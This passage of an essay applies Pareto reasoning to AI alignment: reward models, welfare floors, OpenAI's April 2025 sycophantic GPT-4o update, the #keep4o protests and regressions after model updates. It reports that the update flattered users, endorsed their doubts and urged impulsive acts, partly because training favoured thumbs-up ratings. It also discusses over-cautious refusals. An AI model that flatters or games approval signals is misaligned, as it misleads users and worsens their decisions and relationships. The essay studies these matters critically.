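| Pareto-lenient consensus | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 |
| GAPO, a multiple-gradient method | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 |
| Better of two models trained on one objective | 5.79 | 8.47 | 7.13 |

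Two other methods averaged 6.49 and 6.18. The lenient method dominates GAPO on these scores, as it also did in a test with a smaller model. With 500 test questions, a gap of about half a point is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. But the published spreads measure variation between answers, so they don't show whether a second training run would give the same result.

It is less clear that leniency explains the gap. The lenient method's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was four times GAPO's. When Tan and colleagues removed the discount, scores leveled off lower, but this compared the method with a plain weighted sum, not with a rule that blocks any update that lowers a score. The results also depend heavily on how sharply the method discounts losses. In a test with humor and helpfulness, the sum of the two scores ranged from 1.66 to 2.68, and it was lowest at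 the setting listed for the experiments. So the evidence that the method works is stronger than the evidence that it works by letting scores fall temporarily. A direct test would run the same algorithm with a strict veto and check whether scores that fall under the lenient version later recover.

### Reward models that reverse a unanimous preference

A Pareto rule for updates is only as reliable as the scores it uses. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that a reward model can rank a response above one that every voter prefers.

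Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone chooses x over y is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))),

where r is the score. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Ge and colleagues study the case where each response has a list of numerical features and its score is a weighted sum of them. They assume that each voter's ranking also comes from a weighted sum. Copying any one voter's weights would therefore respect every unanimous preference, but fitting the weights to everybody's comparisons may not. Their proof covers a broad class of fitting methods besides Bradley–Terry.

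Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the problem with a single voter and a limit on the size of the weights. In this version of their example, the squares of the two weights must add up to 1:

| Response | Features | Voter's score (weights 0.1 and 1) | Fitted score (weights about 1 and 0.004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 |
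| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.009 | −0.01 |

The voter prefers c to b, but the reward model ranks b higher. Response a differs from the other two mainly in the first feature, where the gap is large, so putting weight on that feature makes two of the three recorded choices much more likely. Responses b and c are so similar that ranking them wrongly makes the third choice only slightly less likely.

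Ge and colleagues impose no limit on the weights, but disagreement among voters in effect limits them. Large weights produce confident predictions, and when voters disagree about a pair, a confident prediction is badly wrong for some of them. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the result to a budget: the more of it common or large differences use, the less is left for rare or small ones.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how often a learned reward reverses a unanimous preference, using data in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements. A linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.24 percent of the unanimous preferences it was fitted to. A method that penalizes the reward for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong reversed 0.44 percent. For pairs on which only a majority agreed, the rates were 22.7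 and 1.7 percent, respectively. Reversals of unanimous preferences were uncommon in this dataset, but a developer who scores millions of responses could still encounter them often.

### Choosing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward model can still contradict unanimous preferences, whether its score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks of any fixed size that work from fixed features, and for transformers (the networks behind current language models) with any fixed architecture.

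They then ask whether better data would help. Subtracting one response's features from another's gives a difference with a direction and a length. In the example, the difference between a and b has length 1, and the difference between c and b has length 0.014. If we rescale all differences to the same length before fitting, the weights become about 0.68 and 0.73, and c correctly ranks above b. But adding one more comparison like the one between a and b would reverse the ranking again, so directions matter too.

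Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if at least two voters differ, and the comparisons have equal lengths and cover all directions evenly, a linear reward respects every unanimous preference. This includes preferences about responses that are not in the data. If the lengths vary with direction, the guarantee can fail despite even coverage. Developers can easily equalize lengths, but covering all directions evenly is harder. Nasipuri and her coauthors used 768 features, and real comparisons are unlikely to spread evenly over that many dimensions. Reweighting the data may help, but developers would sometimes have to collect more.

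Hollender and Kraiczy mostly intend the voters to be principles, because large groups of human raters seldom all agree. If the principles are helpfulness and avoiding toxicity, respecting unanimity means that a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another never scores higher. This only removes dominated options, which is the weaker use of the Pareto comparison, so it is hard to object to.

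### Limits on harm instead of a ban on losses

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, return to people as voters. They estimate each person's preferences from that person's own choices, again as a weighted sum of features. A person's welfare U under a model is what they gain compared with a model that picks at random between two responses. Training then maximizes a weighted total while keeping each person i above a floor bᵢ:

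maximize w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, with Uᵢ ≥ bᵢ for everyone.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that maximizing a weighted total while keeping each person at or above a floor is the same as maximizing a total with adjusted weights, wᵢ + ηᵢ. The extra weight ηᵢ is zero for anyone above their floor, so only people at their floor can count for more. Raising the floors can't increase the original total, and each further rise of the same size lowers it by at least as much as the one before. The same method works for groups, though a group can stay above its floor while some of its members lose.

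Suppose a model answers two kinds of question equally often and can answer each in a new style or an old one. These are the gains from the new style:

| Question | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 1 | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| Kind 2 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

A Pareto filter that starts from the old style and considers each kind of question separately blocks both changes. A floor applies to a person's whole experience of the model. Over one question of each kind, the listed amounts add up to 2, 2 and 1. Always using the new style gives each person half of their total compared with picking styles at random, so everyone is above a floor of zero. If only the first kind of question came up, the model would have to pick at random to meet a floor of zero, but with a floor of −0.25 it could use the new style three-quarters of the time.

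Wojtowicz and colleagues tried the method on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared AI responses. A model that maximized total welfare left some people worse off than random choice would have, as did one that learned from everyone's pooled comparisons. The floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people.

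Being no worse off than with random answers is a low standard. A developer could instead set each person's floor at their welfare under the present model, which would turn the method into a Pareto filter. The present model always meets those floors, so the problem would always have a solution, but there might be no solution better than the present model.

The weighted total also requires interpersonal comparisons, and the measure used for them is doubtful. The Bradley–Terry model infers strong preferences from consistent choices, so someone who always picks the same kind of answer counts for more than someone who wavers, whether or not they care more. A floor of zero avoids this problem because it depends only on whether each person gains or loses. All the guarantees assume that the features capture what people care about and that developers know which questions users will ask. Wojtowicz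 and colleagues leave open who should set the floors, and point out that ordinary training already distributes harm when developers choose whose comparisons to collect.

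## Whether a change to a widely used AI system can leave nobody worse off

Suppose the company behind a popular chatbot changes it only when nobody would be worse off. Few changes would qualify because so many people are affected, but some look harmless enough that they might.

The table lists the likely losers from seven changes. The middle columns cover only the effects on people of their own use of the chatbot. The last column adds people who lose because someone else uses it. Many of them may be users too.

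| Change | Users who may lose by the preference standard | Users who may lose by the wellbeing standard | Further losers if everyone counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a wrong answer | people who like the false answer | people the mistake happened to help | people who profited from others' mistake |
| Faster replies with identical content | almost nobody | people who already use it too much | rival companies, victims of scams |
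| A new optional setting | people who would rather not be tempted | people who choose it unwisely | people hurt by what others do with it |
| Less flattery by default | people who enjoy flattery | people who need encouragement | people who would rather not receive an apology |
| Stricter refusal of dangerous requests | anyone whose request it refuses | people with a legitimate need | people those users would have helped |
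| Replacing a model | people who like the old one | people the old one served better | people who depend on those users |
| Keeping the old model beside the new one | almost nobody | people who switch and do worse | whoever pays to run both |

If everyone counts, probably none of the seven passes. Even correcting a mistake can hurt someone. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells tenants that a landlord may keep their deposit without giving a reason. After the correction, tenants ask for their money back, and the landlords who lose it are worse off by either standard. Most people would ignore that loss because the landlords had no right to the money, but the Pareto comparison contains no information about rights.

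Faster replies come closest to leaving nobody worse off if only users count. But scammers also get faster replies and can write to more victims in a day, and people who sell the same work the system does may lose income.

A new setting that is off by default leaves the chatbot unchanged for anyone who ignores it. It can still hurt people who switch it on against their own interests, or whose employer makes them switch it on.

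Stricter refusals are the hardest case for a defender of the filter. A nurse and a poisoner may both ask how much of a medicine is lethal, and if the chatbot cannot tell them apart, a stricter rule denies both an answer. The company could ignore the poisoner's loss, but the nurse's loss alone would block the change, however many lives it would save. If the stricter rule were already in force, the filter would also block relaxing it, because that would put some potential victims in more danger.

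### Flattery that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, led it to endorse users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched the update. The company finished the rollout on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28.

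The user trial relied on overall measures such as ratings and usage patterns, so even a perfect result could not have shown that nobody was made worse off. User ratings may also have contributed to the problem, because OpenAI had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favor agreeable answers.

The company believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have together produced the flattery. A Pareto filter can fail in the same way if people compare each proposal with the original system and then adopt several at once. To avoid this, they have to test each change on top of the ones they have already accepted.

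Once the flattering version was the status quo, a strict filter based on preferences would have stopped OpenAI from withdrawing it if even one user preferred it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how flattery affects people in a quarrel in two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in the place of someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read an AI response that took either their side or the other side. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

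| Effect of the flattering version | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | up 62% | up 25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | down 28% | down 10% |
| Rated quality of the response | up 9% | up 9% |
| Stated likelihood of using the AI again | up 13% | up 13% |

The published version of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, which brought the total to 2,405 participants. Flattery reduced people's willingness to make amends whether they thought a person or an AI had written the response.

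The experiments probably overstate how much an ordinary reduction in flattery would achieve. In the real-conflict experiment, the alternative chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so it was not neutral. Nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts, so participants may sometimes have been right not to apologize. Each participant saw only one version, so the results show a difference in average ratings but not how many individuals would choose flattery.

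Even so, this is good evidence that people can like a chatbot more when it gives them worse advice. If the filter counts users' preferences, it would probably block a reduction in flattery. If it counts wellbeing, the reduction would help many users and the people they have quarreled with, but the filter would block it if even one anxious user gave up a worthwhile project for lack of encouragement.

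### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model as an option for paying users. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had restored access because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It also said that by January only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

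That share, 0.1 percent of 100 million users, is 100,000 people. It is also a poor measure of how many people were left worse off. Some of those who still chose GPT-4o may have done so out of habit and hardly missed it. Others may have wanted it but had no paid subscription. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) also notes that from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch to a different model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. People who valued GPT-4o for those conversations then had less reason to select it.

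Two large studies of the protest show what people thought they had lost. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on the social network X from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 13 percent described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, 27 percent described an emotional attachment to it, and 6 percent described both. One user had treated the model as a partner in a creative business, and another mourned a "digital friend". Of the posts that complained about a loss of choice, 28 percent demanded rights, compared with 15 percent of the other posts.

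Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify them. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, and many gave two:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of the responses | 31% |
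| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal support or a shared working history | 11% |

These percentages are rough. Wu has so far published only a preliminary check of the classification, in which one person and five AI models coded the reasons in 200 posts.

Neither study can show how many users were left worse off, or by how much. People who were happy with the new model had little reason to post under #keep4o, and many people who missed the old one may not use X. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. Wu's came from 6,270 accounts, with an average of almost ten posts each, so the number of posts is a poor guide to the number of people. Users may also exaggerate their grief or anger for an audience. The mix of complaints also depends on who posts. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts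 from the first 48 hours and found emotional attachment in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones.

Applying a strict filter doesn't require these numbers, because at least one of the people behind 6,270 accounts was very likely sincere. The numbers do matter for any weaker rule that depends on how many people lose or how badly.

In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that people were still campaigning for GPT-4o eight months after its retirement. In November, OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Sol the default in ChatGPT and set December 23 as the retirement date for GPT-5.6, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026). Users protested again, and Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that fans of GPT-5.6 consider its replacement inferior. GPT-5.6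 belongs to the same series as the model that replaced GPT-4o. A popular replacement thus creates a new group of people who will lose when it is replaced.

### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many of the protesters felt that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, with a later model called o4-mini, and with GPT-5-mini, the smallest GPT-5 model. An automated tool scored all 2,100 responses from 1 to 10:

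| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance, but the differences in noticing a crisis and avoiding unsafe advice were not. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for noticing the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third exchanges, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But in a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini only 7.64. So neither model dominates the other, even on these three measures.

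The results do not refute the users' complaints. Keeman and Keeman compared GPT-4o with the smallest GPT-5 model, not the full one, and used a scoring tool that their own company sells, without checking it against human experts. They also accessed GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for developers. Wu notes that OpenAI has not made a fixed copy of the last ChatGPT version of GPT-4o available there, so Keeman and Keeman may have tested a different version from the one people missed. All three models also scored so close to the maximum for empathy that the scale may not capture differences that users notice.

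A user who liked GPT-4o's manner is worse off by the preference standard, regardless of its empathy score. By the wellbeing standard, GPT-5-mini might be safer for a teenager in crisis and GPT-4o for someone who has panic attacks.

People also want incompatible things from the same default. Wu reports that OpenAI counted reduced unhealthy emotional reliance among the improvements in GPT-5, while many protesters wanted to keep GPT-4o because of their relationship with it. In its retirement notice, OpenAI promised fewer overly cautious or preachy responses. That is an improvement for Ben, who wants a direct answer about his medication, but Cleo might act on a direct answer when she should have seen a doctor. If both get the same default, making it more or less cautious is likely to leave one of them worse off.

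### Questions that the old version got right

A new version of a model can do better overall and still fail on questions that the old version answered correctly. Researchers call such a case a *negative flip*. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured how often this happens when developers update small, openly available models. Among the five main updates they studied, the share of formerly correct answers that became wrong ranged from 2.6 to 55.2 percent, depending on the update and the test. These are some of the results:

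| Update | Type of question | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | school mathematics | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | school mathematics | +35.6 | 4.9% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | programming | +2.2 | 10.1% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | multiple choice | +8.2 | 27.4% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | harder mathematics | +1.8 | 55.2% |

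In the multiple-choice test, the old Qwen model answered 999 of 3,000 questions correctly. The new one got 274 of those wrong but correctly answered 520 that the old one had missed, so the total rose to 1,245.

Some flips may be due to chance, because a model that gets only a third of its multiple-choice answers right has probably guessed some of them. The models were also far weaker than today's leading systems, which probably have lower flip rates on these tests. But a company that corrects one answer by retraining the whole model cannot assume that the other correct answers will stay correct.

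A negative flip makes the answer to one question worse, but it does not necessarily make the user worse off. Suppose users ask questions drawn at random from the multiple-choice test. Someone who asks one question has a 9 percent chance of losing a correct answer. Someone who asks ten has about a 20 percent chance of getting fewer correct answers than before. That chance falls to about 4 percent for 100 questions and roughly one in eight million for 1,000. Among a billion users who each asked 1,000 questions, more than a hundred would still get fewer correct answers than before.

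However, people don't ask questions at random. An accountant may ask about the same few tax rules every day, and if the new version is worse at those rules, using it more will add to the accountant's losses.

Companies can try to prevent some of these losses. An earlier method, MUSCLE (2024), trains an extra component to make a new version more compatible with the old one. Sheng and Lu instead sent the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old model. In one programming test, this repaired 29 percent of negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In a mathematics test, a similar method repaired 27 percent but slightly lowered accuracy, because the old model also gave wrong answers to some questions that the new one would have answered correctly.

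### Keeping what people already have

The surest way to protect users of an old model is to keep it available. If GPT-4o had stayed in the menu beside GPT-5, users could have chosen whether to switch. Adding GPT-5 this way might be a Pareto improvement if only users count and the company judges how well off they are by their preferences.

Somebody still has to pay for running both models. The company could charge the cost only to users of the old model, but they would then pay more for what they already had. It could also try to cover the cost with revenue from new customers, without reducing anyone else's service.

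If a company could make only Pareto improvements, it could not remove a model that people rely on, so it might have to run every popular model forever. It would also have to keep offering GPT-4o to teenagers in crisis if even one adult preferred it, unless it could restrict the model by age.

Optional settings cost less than keeping an old model available. OpenAI said it was ready to retire GPT-4o partly because newer models let users choose a friendlier style and adjust the warmth of responses. These controls help people who miss a tone, but they are less useful to users who saw no equivalent alternative. Such users wrote 28 percent of the reason-giving posts in Wu's study. The controls also don't protect other people affected by a user's choice to be flattered, such as a partner waiting for an apology.

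Developers who build on a model can often *pin* a version, so that their software keeps using that fixed copy when newer ones appear. This protects them from unexpected negative flips, but usually only for a time. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists the first version of GPT-4o among the 17 models due to shut down that day, along with versions that customers had trained for their own purposes.

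*Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026) reports that companies almost never delete a retired model completely, and that some retired models keep running outside the main app. One GPT-4o supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that others could run it. OpenAI would no longer have to pay to run the model, but it also could not withdraw it if people used it to harm others.

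Notice before retiring a model gives people time to finish projects, save old conversations and try alternatives. OpenAI gave almost no warning in August 2025, two weeks in 2026 for GPT-4o and about a month for GPT-5.6. Naito suggests a short period in which both models are available. Someone who still prefers the old model when that period ends still loses it. A company could instead announce an end date when it launches a model. If the baseline is the future that people had reason to expect, retiring the model on that date leaves them no worse off, though they may be just as sad about it.

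### Paying, averaging and tolerating losses

A company can identify users of an old model more easily than a government can identify workers displaced by a machine, because it has records of who chose the model and how often. It could refund their subscriptions or pay for the time they need to rebuild their work. If retiring the model saves more than this costs, everyone might gain. But the records do not show how much each person lost, and someone who has lost what felt like a friend may not accept any sum. In Wu's study, only 311 of the 27,560 posts that made a demand asked for a specific remedy such as financial compensation. The posts were self-selected, so they can't show what most users would accept, but compensation was clearly not the campaign's main demand.

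Judging by group makes the test easier to pass, but the result depends on how the company defines the groups. ChatGPT users as a whole may have gained when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, while people who used GPT-4o daily lost. Even among them, a lonely retiree and a novelist may have lost very different things.

The company could also judge a change by its expected effect on each person. Someone who knows only the averages from the Qwen test can expect about eight more correct answers per 100 questions, although some people will get fewer. Stricter refusals may also pass this test if everyone faces a similar small risk of poisoning and rarely needs the information the chatbot withholds. Of the relaxed tests, this one works best for people who do not yet know how a change will affect them, but it works poorly for the nurse and the accountant, who can already predict that they will lose.

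Finally, the company could accept changes that leave a small share of users worse off. A limit of one user in 1,000 would have allowed the retirement of GPT-4o if OpenAI's figure of 0.1 percent was correct. But twenty such changes in a year could hurt 2 percent of users once each, or the same 0.1 percent twenty times.

A limit on the number of people made worse off also treats all losses alike, so someone who misses a friendly tone counts as much as someone whose suicidal message goes unnoticed. The company could limit the size of each loss as well, but it would then have to decide how much disappointment to accept among people who loved GPT-4o in exchange for a better chance of noticing that a 17-year-old is in danger.
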